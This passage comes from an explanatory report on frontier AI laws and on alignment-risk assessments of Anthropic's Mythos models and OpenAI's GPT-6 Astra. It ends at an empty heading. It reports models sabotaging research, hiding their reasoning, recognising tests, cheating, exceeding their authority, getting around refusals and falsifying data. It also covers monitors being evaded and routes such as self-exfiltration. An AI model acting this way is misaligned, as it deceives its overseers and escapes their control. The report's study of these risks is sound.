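The state laws also cover internal deployment. A large developer must explain in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to make extensive internal use of a model. It must also explain how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The developer then has to send the state, every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the summary goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the developer can specify another reasonable schedule. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires the summary to go to an office in the Department of Financial Services, which has to agree to any different schedule. Both states exempt the summaries from public-records requests. Officials may therefore learn about an internal model that the public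 never hears of, but they see only the developer's summary.

Both laws also treat some misbehaviour as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody gets hurt. Developers must report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. This requirement is the clearest reference to propensity in either law, and it covers internal models. In California, developers have 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. In New York, they will have 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

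EU duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this can include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others or that affects people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) notes that the exclusion for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Even so, the rules would be hard to apply to a model that a company uses only in its American offices and never offers in Europe.

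### Disclosure and the power to stop a release

None of the three laws requires a regulator to approve a model before release. The EU's comes closest to giving a regulator the power to stop a release. A signatory to the Code agrees to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must give the AI Office its report before placing the model on the market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to a model and have it recalled, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

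The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure. Neither allows officials to block a model because it is too dangerous. New York will forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement contains names, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety results. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

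Both states considered stricter laws. California's SB 1047, which the California State Assembly's analysis treats as the predecessor of SB 53, would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The New York legislature passed a similar prohibition in June 2025, but the 2026 amendments removed it before it took effect. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

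The state laws still give the companies' frameworks some force. In California, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer whose framework prohibits releasing a certain model without stronger safeguards can't lawfully ignore that rule, but it can change the rule if it publishes the new version and its justification within 30 days. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The EU maximum for a developer with $10 billion in annual turnover would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation.

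Federal policy could weaken the state laws. An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, contains only voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed under it to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

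### A popular office assistant under the three laws

Suppose a company trains an office assistant using 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 80% of the EU threshold and 8% of the states' threshold. The assistant can read customers' email, edit their files and pay their invoices. It has 40 million users, including 30,000 registered business users in the EU, and performs 20 billion tasks a year for all its users. In one task out of 10,000, it makes an unauthorised payment, which averages $600. It therefore makes 2 million unauthorised payments a year, totalling $1.2 billion.

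| | Does the law cover this model? | What must the developer do? | Can a regulator stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as a general-purpose model; the stricter rules apply only if the Commission designates it | Document the model; if designated, also assess and reduce systemic risks | Not in advance, but the Commission can restrict or recall it |
| SB 53 | No | Nothing under this law | No |
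| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Nothing under this law | No |

The EU could do the most about this assistant. Its 30,000 business users are three times the threshold in Annex XIII, and its tools and autonomy would also support designation. The Commission would then make an overall assessment, under the recital that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. But the developer has to notify the Commission unprompted only when a model meets the capability condition, so officials or the Act's scientific panel would have to notice the assistant themselves. Paying invoices is not a listed high-risk use, but if an employer used the assistant to screen job applicants, that use would come under the high-risk rules from December 2027.

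Under the California and New York laws, the assistant's permissions and users make no difference, because its model isn't a frontier model. If the same company had also trained a frontier model, California's law would encourage but not require it to report critical safety incidents involving the assistant. The law would also protect certain safety employees who reported a catastrophic danger from the assistant, because that part of the law covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models.

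Even if the company had used 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the $1.2 billion might not meet the definition of catastrophic risk, because it would come from 2 million separate payments and the definition requires a single incident. A lawyer might argue that one shared fault makes the payments a single incident, but the laws don't define "incident". By contrast, a large developer that trained a grammar tutor with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and sold it to 1,000 people would have to publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments.

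### Why the laws use computing power

SB 53 includes practical criteria that favour this kind of threshold. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Computing power does well on all three. A capability test gives no result until after training, and a model that recognises the test may hide its abilities, which wouldn't affect a measure of how much computing power its developer used. The number of users isn't known until after release.

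The recitals of the EU AI Act describe computing power as an approximation of capability and require thresholds to be strong predictors of capabilities and systemic risk. They also allow thresholds to account for the number of users, though the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations doesn't.

The main objection is that the approximation gets worse over time. Developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power, for example by using a stronger model's outputs as training data. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which improves its results without adding to the training total. A fixed threshold misses some dangerous models as a result, while covering more and more ordinary ones. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's website, the experts who led the drafting of the EU Code wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers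 would have systemic-risk duties. They warned that the threshold had perhaps suited the handful of models it covered when the Act passed, but might soon stop working as intended. California's legislature acknowledged the opposite problem in SB 53, writing that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

Even a perfect measure of a model's capability would not show how often the model takes misaligned actions or what people let it do. For example, under the EU's guidelines on modified models, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields explains that if the original figure is unknown, a third of the legal threshold applies instead. Connecting a model to ten million bank accounts uses no training compute, so it would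 not meet this test.

Computing power is still a sensible way to decide which developers must test their models before release, because it is known early. User numbers and permissions wouldn't meet California's requirement for early certainty, but a developer knows both once its model is in use, and regulators could verify them from the developer's records. A law could therefore keep the compute threshold for new models and add a second trigger based on users and permissions. Annex XIII already has a user threshold, set at 10,000 business users, but crossing it doesn't oblige the developer to do anything until the Commission acts.

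## Claude Mythos Preview, the best-aligned model with the highest assessed risk

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes it as the company's best-aligned model to date "by a significant margin". Yet the company judges that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released. Anthropic's staff were already using it widely, but outside the company only selected partners had access.

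A model can be the best aligned and still pose the highest risk, because risk depends on more than how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic did not publish most of the quantities needed to determine whether both were true of Mythos Preview.

### The mountaineering guide

Anthropic explains the two statements by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the experienced one for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. The extra difficulty and skill "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

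Anthropic gives three reasons why the same could happen with an AI model:

- **Failures do more damage.** A more capable model can cause greater harm when it acts against its user's wishes, and Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems.
- **The work is harder to check.** A more capable model often chooses methods that an ordinary user finds unintuitive.
- **People trust it more.** They give a reliable model wider permissions and more autonomy, and they watch it less closely.

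These reasons correspond to how severe a misaligned action would be, the chance that nothing stops it, and the model's opportunities to take one. The third reason already applied at Anthropic, where staff used Mythos Preview more broadly than earlier models, often with wider permissions and less human contact.

Yalvaçer, in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, calls the combination a puzzle that Anthropic "does not really clarify". The mechanism is clear enough, but the comparison shows only that risk *can* rise as behaviour improves. It rises only if the other factors, multiplied together, grow by more than the rate of misbehaviour falls. In this invented example, a new model misbehaves at a tenth of the old one's rate:

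| | Tasks | Misaligned actions per 10,000 tasks | Share that nothing stops | Average damage | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 million | 10 | 10% | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| New model, same work | 1 million | 1 | 10% | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| New model, somewhat more trust | 2 million | 1 | 10% | $3,000 | $60,000 |
| New model, much more trust | 5 million | 1 | 20% | $3,000 | $300,000 |

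In the last row, the new model does five times as many tasks, the share of unstopped actions doubles, and the damage per unstopped action triples. Together these changes would raise expected damage 30-fold, but behaviour is ten times better, so expected damage only triples. In the row above, the combined increase is only sixfold, so the new model is safer than the old one despite doing harder work and being used more widely.

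The guide comparison also makes the increase in risk seem more inevitable than it is. A company chooses what work to give its model, just as clients choose the climb. Anthropic could have kept Mythos Preview on the tasks and permissions of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. The model would probably have been safer, though less useful.

### How often the model misbehaved

Anthropic built a new test of destructive behaviour for Mythos Preview. The model takes over a half-finished task that is hard to complete without side effects, and it has little time and can't ask anyone for guidance. Another AI simulates the computer system the model works on. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 0.3% of runs and was "ineffective" in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe solution.

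*Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the system card, gives the values for earlier models from the card's charts. On this test, the combined failure rate was 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 0.8% for Mythos Preview. (The summary calls all of these failures destructive, but the totals include the ineffective runs.) Other tests measured how often a model cheated when it could not complete a task as asked. For example, a model told to forward a nonexistent email might write one and forward that.

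| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive or ineffective action in a simulated system | 8.2% | 0.8% | About 10 times |
| Cheating on desktop tasks, with instructions not to | 31.6% | 3.8% | About 8 times |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks, with instructions not to | 37.5% | 20.0% | About 2 times |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks, without such instructions | 45.0% | 37.5% | 1.2 times |

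The size of the improvement therefore depends heavily on the test. For risk to have risen, the other factors together would have had to grow more than tenfold if the first row represents real use, but by just over 20% if the last row does.

Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, on a few tests. An outside partner gave early versions research tasks in which the model had apparently already begun to sabotage the work. One version continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. The partner did not find the model starting sabotage unprompted, but warned that the model could probably tell it was being tested. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about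 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests.

Anthropic also monitored the model's use in real work inside the company. Its software found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than two in a million. A long task can contain hundreds of responses, so the rate per task can be much higher. If attempts occurred independently at a rate of one in 10,000 responses, about 2% of 200-response tasks would include at least one.

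Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all involving early versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it stopped similar evaluations for every user. The harm in such a case depends on the model's permissions, since a model that could control only the researcher's own jobs could not have disrupted anyone else's.

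Anthropic attributes the rise in the number of incidents mainly to wider use and, to a lesser extent, to slightly worse behaviour in the early versions. This is the most direct evidence for the guide comparison, but outsiders can't calculate an incident rate because Anthropic did not publish how much its use of the model had grown.

Every version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolated a model's propensities. A release rule based only on those tests would have approved the early versions more readily than Opus 4.6. Anthropic admits it did not know how much risk those early versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

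Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from its staff's coding agents for a 24-hour alignment review, the first time it had done this with any model, because training had shown a large gain in capability. The tests included replaying a week of real internal coding requests, but they had too few long sessions to reveal rare behaviour. The most worrying actions emerged only later, in monitored use, so Anthropic discovered the risk through the same exposure that contributed to it.

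### Attempt and success in the Alignment Risk Update

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the same day as the system card, divides the risk into the chance that the model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds. Anthropic judges the chance of an attempt from alignment tests, training records, experience with earlier models and monitored internal use. It judges the chance of success from its monitoring and security, and from tests of how well the model can act covertly.

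It then applies both judgements to six of the eight routes to catastrophe from its February Risk Report, all of them inside Anthropic. For each, it rates the strength of the reasons to expect no major harm:

| Route | Evidence that the model would not try | Barriers if it did |
|---|---|---|
| Doing slightly worse work across many safety research tasks | Moderate | Moderate, because staff check its work; monitoring is weak |
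| Sabotaging particular safety projects | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting hidden flaws in code | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Weak |
| Copying itself out of the company | Moderate | Weak, but Anthropic expects limited harm |
| Running an unauthorised copy inside the company | Weak; moderate evidence that it would not use the copy for harm | Weak |

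Anthropic rates none of these reasons as strong. Its overall conclusion, that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models", depends on several moderate and weak reasons taken together.

As background to its assessment, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview did much the same range of internal work as Opus 4.6, in some settings without frequent human contact. The model could not manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions that the six routes require, so Anthropic does not rely on limited permissions alone to rule out any route.

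Anthropic does not estimate how many opportunities the model gets. If staff doubled their use of it, the expected number of attempts would double, even if every rating in the table stayed the same. The method works better for a question like whether the model could plant a hidden flaw at all than for estimating how often it will delete someone's files.

How the model is used also affects the estimate of whether it would attempt harm. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to start adding flaws to code only once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed this behaviour, but monitoring of the model's work caught it. Anthropic points out that such a model would have done no harm inside the company, because staff did not use models in the way that triggered the behaviour. A new tool could have quickly changed how they used models. A propensity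 measured under one pattern of use may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour under another.

### Whether monitoring would catch it

Anthropic expects its monitoring to catch most kinds of sabotage, partly because it thinks a model that attacked once would probably attack again. It supports this with a calculation that assumes a model has many independent opportunities to attack and the same probability of attacking at each one. Even if that probability is the one most likely to produce exactly one attack, the chance of exactly one attack is only about 37%.

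However, that 63% includes a 37% chance of no attack at all. If the model attacks at least once, the chance that it attacks again is only about 42%, and lower for a model that attacks more rarely. The calculation therefore doesn't show that a model that attacks once will probably attack again. The calculation is least reassuring about rare sabotage, which tests are also least likely to reveal.

The monitoring had other weaknesses. A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat it, and the best strategy escaped detection almost every time. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to discover such a strategy without being told about it, but acknowledged that it relied significantly on keeping its defences secret. A technical error had also given the scoring software access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. The monitors read that reasoning, and the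 error may have taught the model to leave some of its thoughts out of it.

The rating rose partly because Anthropic trusted Mythos Preview with more, as in the guide comparison. According to the update, it also rose because Anthropic was less confident than before that its model would not attempt serious harm. Mythos Preview was better than earlier models at acting covertly. In one set of tests with long written reasoning, it completed hidden side tasks undetected about 3.8% of the time, while earlier models almost never did. Its jump in capability also made experience with earlier models less useful for predicting its behavior. Anthropic was therefore less sure that the model's good test results reflected how it would really behave.

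In *Claude Mythos*, under the heading "Mundane Alignment Is Excellent", Mowshowitz finds the model highly aligned for practical purposes, by the standards of language models. This is compatible with Anthropic's doubts, because a model can make far fewer everyday mistakes while its developer becomes less able to rule out a rare, well-hidden one.

### Why Anthropic restricted access

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public mainly because people could misuse it, not because it judged the model misaligned. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers with little human help, and attackers could have used that ability. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month, and that 99% of them had yet to be addressed.

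Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave them time to fix flaws before others could find those flaws with a similar model. The programme's terms limited them to defensive security work. Anthropic monitored their requests for misuse but did not block suspicious ones, because legitimate defenders also need to write and test attacks.

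Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. Mythos Preview met the policy's usage threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, as some earlier models had, but the policy requires only disclosure at that threshold.

Restricting access reduced one part of the misalignment risk. Because so few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview, the April update left out external use, including the February report's two routes through other AI developers and major governments. The partners could still suffer ordinary damage, and Anthropic urged them not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to reverse.

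But the restriction did not affect the six internal routes. Staff had been able to use an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement, and its work involved the company's most sensitive systems. Most of the assessed misalignment risk came from internal use, and Anthropic had not limited the release to contain a misaligned model.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that misuse and misalignment could also combine if unauthorised users gained access to the model and caused a loss-of-control incident, deliberately or by accident. Restricting access limits exposure only while the restriction works, and people who evade it are unlikely to supervise the model as carefully as the approved partners do.

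### One model, two products

Anthropic publicly released a more capable successor in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, dated 9 June, describes them as two configurations of one model that share the same weights. Fable 5 is for general use. Its classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or building frontier AI models, as well as attempts to copy the model's abilities through its outputs. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Opus 4.8 answers these requests instead. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards and is available only to trusted partners, beginning with those in Project Glasswing.

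| | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External access | Selected partners | Trusted partners | General public |
| Most dangerous capabilities | Available | Available | Largely blocked |
| Alignment in tests | Best of the three | Slightly weaker than Mythos Preview | A mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, depending on the request |

Anthropic could therefore manage hazard and exposure separately for each product. It released Fable 5 to a very large audience with limits on what the model would do, and restricted who could use Mythos 5. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because the classifiers repeatedly routed requests to the older model.

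The June release is also the clearest evidence that misalignment had not determined who got access. Anthropic found the new model slightly less well aligned than Mythos Preview and modestly more capable, yet it released a version of the new model, Fable 5, to the public two months after withholding Mythos Preview. The main change was that Anthropic now had misuse safeguards it considered strong enough. Those safeguards would do little to stop Fable 5 from deleting a customer's files during ordinary programming work, and Anthropic acknowledges that the underlying model still occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to finish a task.

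The safeguards also burden legitimate users. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz says the range of biology questions that Fable 5 passes to Opus 4.8 is sometimes comically broad. He also notes that users must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days.

With general access, the assessment again had to cover the risk routes through other AI developers and governments. Anthropic considers its monitoring weak for both, because it sees much less of what happens at a customer. It therefore relies more on evidence that the model would not attempt sabotage and on limits on the model's use. Its terms forbid other developers to use Claude to build competing models, and the new classifiers make Fable 5 less useful for that work. Anthropic also expects governments to adopt AI cautiously, though it does not control whether they do.

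Anthropic left its overall rating at very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview. The two external routes were not new to the company, because Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 had already been on general release. The rating also covers only routes to catastrophe, so everyday damage could grow greatly with the number of customers without affecting it. Anthropic raised the rating in August because of incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

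## GPT-6 Astra, a release at the Critical level

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level, and OpenAI's framework restricted it. Anthropic, by contrast, had withheld Mythos Preview from the public although its own policy did not require this. OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August 2026, added safeguards, and released it to the public as GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI described Astra as its most aligned model and the most capable it had ever broadly deployed.

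### From the first warning to release

On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model whenever it worked as an agent, including in training and tests. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. The framework's extra precautions apply to models that have reached the Critical level and to models that OpenAI expects to reach it, so OpenAI did not have to be certain that Astra had reached it.

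OpenAI also stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after another unreleased model broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August OpenAI said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many Astra workloads were still on hold. It restarted the large run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and released Astra two days later.

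Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying the company had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". Axios took this as a sign that Astra was showing misalignment. But in its posts that month, OpenAI gave Astra's cyber capability and the Hugging Face breach as the reasons, and reported no misaligned behaviour by Astra. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August risk report.

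OpenAI also had a larger new exposure that week than Astra's release. The company later disclosed that it had been training a newer internal model since 28 August. The essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* points out that about 10,000 agents running on this model worked on a famous mathematics problem from 1 to 5 September, and argues that nobody could have known whether so new a model was aligned. Working on a mathematics problem does not necessarily give agents access to anything sensitive, but on the day of Astra's public release, OpenAI was already making heavy internal use of a stronger model that had been in training for six days.

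### The missing Critical standard

OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a Critical model until OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards it needs. OpenAI does not appear to have published a standard for those safeguards before releasing Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was still rewriting the framework.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what "specified" means. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the standard, so an internal one could be enough. OpenAI had strengthened its security requirements by 7 August, and it let Astra work that met them continue. But on 18 August it wrote that it had defined stronger requirements over the preceding weeks and had only "started implementing" them. An outsider can't tell whether a complete standard existed while the Astra work continued.

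OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on an internal Safeguards Report, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. OpenAI published a summary of the report in the system card, leaving out details that might help attackers.

The framework uses the same phrase for High models, and Stein-Perlman had already objected that it was vague in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Astra's safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models, but OpenAI finished choosing them and judged them sufficient within the same few weeks. If OpenAI had published a standard beforehand, others could have checked whether anything was missing, and OpenAI could have done this without revealing how each safeguard worked.

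### OpenAI's reasons for release

On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed seven points about the launch. Together with the system card and the announcement of 1 September, they give this picture:

| Part of the risk | Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's evidence or measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Higher | Critical in cybersecurity; High in biology and chemistry; below High in AI self-improvement |
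| Propensity | Lower | Fewer misaligned actions in tests, and about half as many serious flags in a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks |
| Exposure: advanced cyber work | More restricted | A small group of testers first, then approved users |
| Exposure: other work | Broad release | Available in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex and OpenAI's programming interfaces |
| Chance that something stops a harmful action | More monitoring | Monitoring for misalignment extended to customers' use of tools |

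The capability finding rested partly on tests in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no technical guidance. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in the official release of a widely used browser, which took 41 hours, and in an operating system, which took under 12. Irregular, an AI security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult cyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI therefore had to weigh mixed evidence, though even the essay criticizing the system card agrees with the Critical rating.

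OpenAI offered Astra widely but restricted access to its cyber capability. Approved defenders can get more of that capability through a programme called Daybreak. Organisations apply to join, and individuals verify their identity. When testers asked Astra to demonstrate that a flaw could be exploited, it completed 2.4% of the requests with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. In authorised simulated attacks, the completion rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%.

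These limits mainly address misuse, but they could also stop a misaligned model from attacking something on its own initiative. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards then in its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. Such safeguards would do much less to stop a model from making an unauthorised payment or deleting a file.

For such actions OpenAI relies on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. The monitor examines Astra's written reasoning and its actions, and can pause or end a conversation. Like much of Anthropic's internal monitoring, it is asynchronous, so a harmful action can take place before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through one programming interface, OpenAI can send an alert but can't connect the requests into a single task or pause them automatically. Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. In August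 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its research work used about 20% as much as running the monitored models.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, because its written reasoning revealed less about misbehaviour and it was better at evading monitors when told to. OpenAI defended the release by arguing that Astra was more likely to respect restrictions. This argument can be sound, because if monitors miss twice the share of misaligned actions but the model attempts half as many, no more of them go unstopped. But the case for release then depends heavily on the evidence about Astra's propensity to misbehave.

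Propensity also helped determine who could use Astra inside OpenAI. The company introduced alignment tests that could block internal use, then restricted deployment for a period before letting most staff use the model as a coding agent. The Preparedness Framework does not require either step. OpenAI did not say what test result would have blocked internal use.

### How Astra behaved in OpenAI's tests

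OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in situations designed to tempt a model into exceeding its authority. For the first three tests, the table shows results at the highest reasoning setting.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target during the hardest cyber tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around an automatic reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Persisted after a warning | 64% | 19% |
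| Misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, without a confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Misaligned outcome in workplace tasks, with a confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first test used the hardest problems from ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises in which a model proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI hid a second text in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the model was not authorized to attack. Retrieving this second text was easier than solving the assigned problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on the infrastructure in more than half of its runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of its runs. When OpenAI repeated the comparison on 22 September with a slightly updated test, GPT-5.6 Sol's attack rate was 59.6% and Astra's was still zero.

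OpenAI designed this test after the Hugging Face incident, which involved similar exercises. It says it did not build training tasks to match the test, though it penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. The test covered only two planted services, so OpenAI calls it limited evidence about other kinds of work.

The next two tests began just after something had blocked the model. In the first, a second AI had refused to let the model run a command outside its permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed by trying a similar command again, and in 0.3% of runs it exploited a gap in the review system. In the second, the model had met a barrier such as an access-denied message. OpenAI wanted it to stop or find an acceptable alternative, and counted looking for a way around the restriction as a failure. Most of these situations had low stakes. OpenAI created both tests after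 Astra's training had finished, so Astra could not have been trained on them.

The workplace tasks used realistic software for email, messaging, sales and project management. OpenAI made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but left a safe way to complete every task. The confirmation policy specified when the model should stop and ask the user for approval, for example before making a purchase. OpenAI gives this policy to the deployed model by default.

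The policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate by 57% but Astra's by only 12%. Sol, Astra's predecessor, had 5.5 times Astra's rate without the policy and 2.7 times with it. Although the policy limits autonomy, it also changed both models' measured propensity. A company that compared the two models without the policy would overestimate how much its customers gained from switching.

With the policy in place, Astra's remaining failures were mostly unauthorised transactions (4.3%) and data disclosures (4.5%). It took no destructive actions and never circumvented a restriction. This suggests that many of the failures were errors of judgement in ambiguous situations, which better obedience to explicit rules might not prevent.

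### Why these rates can't be multiplied by use

Multiplying Astra's 3.0% rate by the number of tasks customers give it is valid only if those tasks are as likely to provoke misalignment as OpenAI's workplace tests. Suppose customers give Astra 100 million tasks a year. If all of them were like the tests, Astra would produce 3 million misaligned outcomes. If only one task in 1,000 were, those 100,000 tasks would produce 3,000 misaligned outcomes. The total would also depend on Astra's rate in the other 99.9 million tasks, which the workplace tests did not measure.

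The planted-target figures are even further from ordinary use. OpenAI chose exceptionally hard cyber problems, some of which may be impossible, and turned off the cyber safeguards that customers would have. It also left out its usual system of safeguards in the tests with warnings and automatic reviewers. The rates, 55.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Astra, therefore don't show how often either model would attack something while working for customers.

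Hard tests are still useful for finding faults and comparing models, because a test in which nearly every model behaves well reveals little about which one is safer. But the result of the comparison depends on the temptation the test presents. Astra's failure rate was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's after warnings, and zero with the planted targets. Neither ratio can be applied to the whole deployment.

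### Results from outside testers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested Astra in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated the results of all Astra's actions, so it could not reach any real system. When the instructions did not mention internet use, Astra took malicious actions against targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions forbade internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). AISI published its own account of the new evaluation on 28 September.

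Like OpenAI's planted-target test, AISI's simulations measured whether Astra would go beyond a hard cyber task to attack something else. Astra's rate was zero in OpenAI's test and 12% in AISI's simulations, so OpenAI's result did not hold even in a closely related situation. The system card gives no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol alongside AISI's results, so they don't show whether Astra was an improvement over Sol.

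A clearer restriction in the instructions also reduced the rate 30-fold without retraining. In actual use, however, people rarely list everything that an agent must leave alone, and an agent with wide permissions has more opportunities to find something they forgot. Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the replies as automated.

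Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that it was, AISI's result would be much weaker evidence about how Astra behaves in real situations. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one, and AISI noted that other companies' models had called parts of a real environment simulated before acting outside their instructions. In separate tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research on its own initiative.

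Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do.

Apollo nevertheless concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, because Apollo had little time and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. Across Apollo's tests, Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for an earlier model, GPT-5.5, at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

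Recognising half of the tests could not by itself explain Astra's low falsification rate. If Astra recognised half of the 10,000 runs as tests and had no failures in those, all 17 failures would come from the other 5,000, a rate of 0.34%, still about a hundredth of GPT-5.6 Sol's. The result is more doubtful if Astra also recognised tests without mentioning it in its reasoning, because Apollo could not then identify which runs to exclude.

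### The dispute over zero attempts

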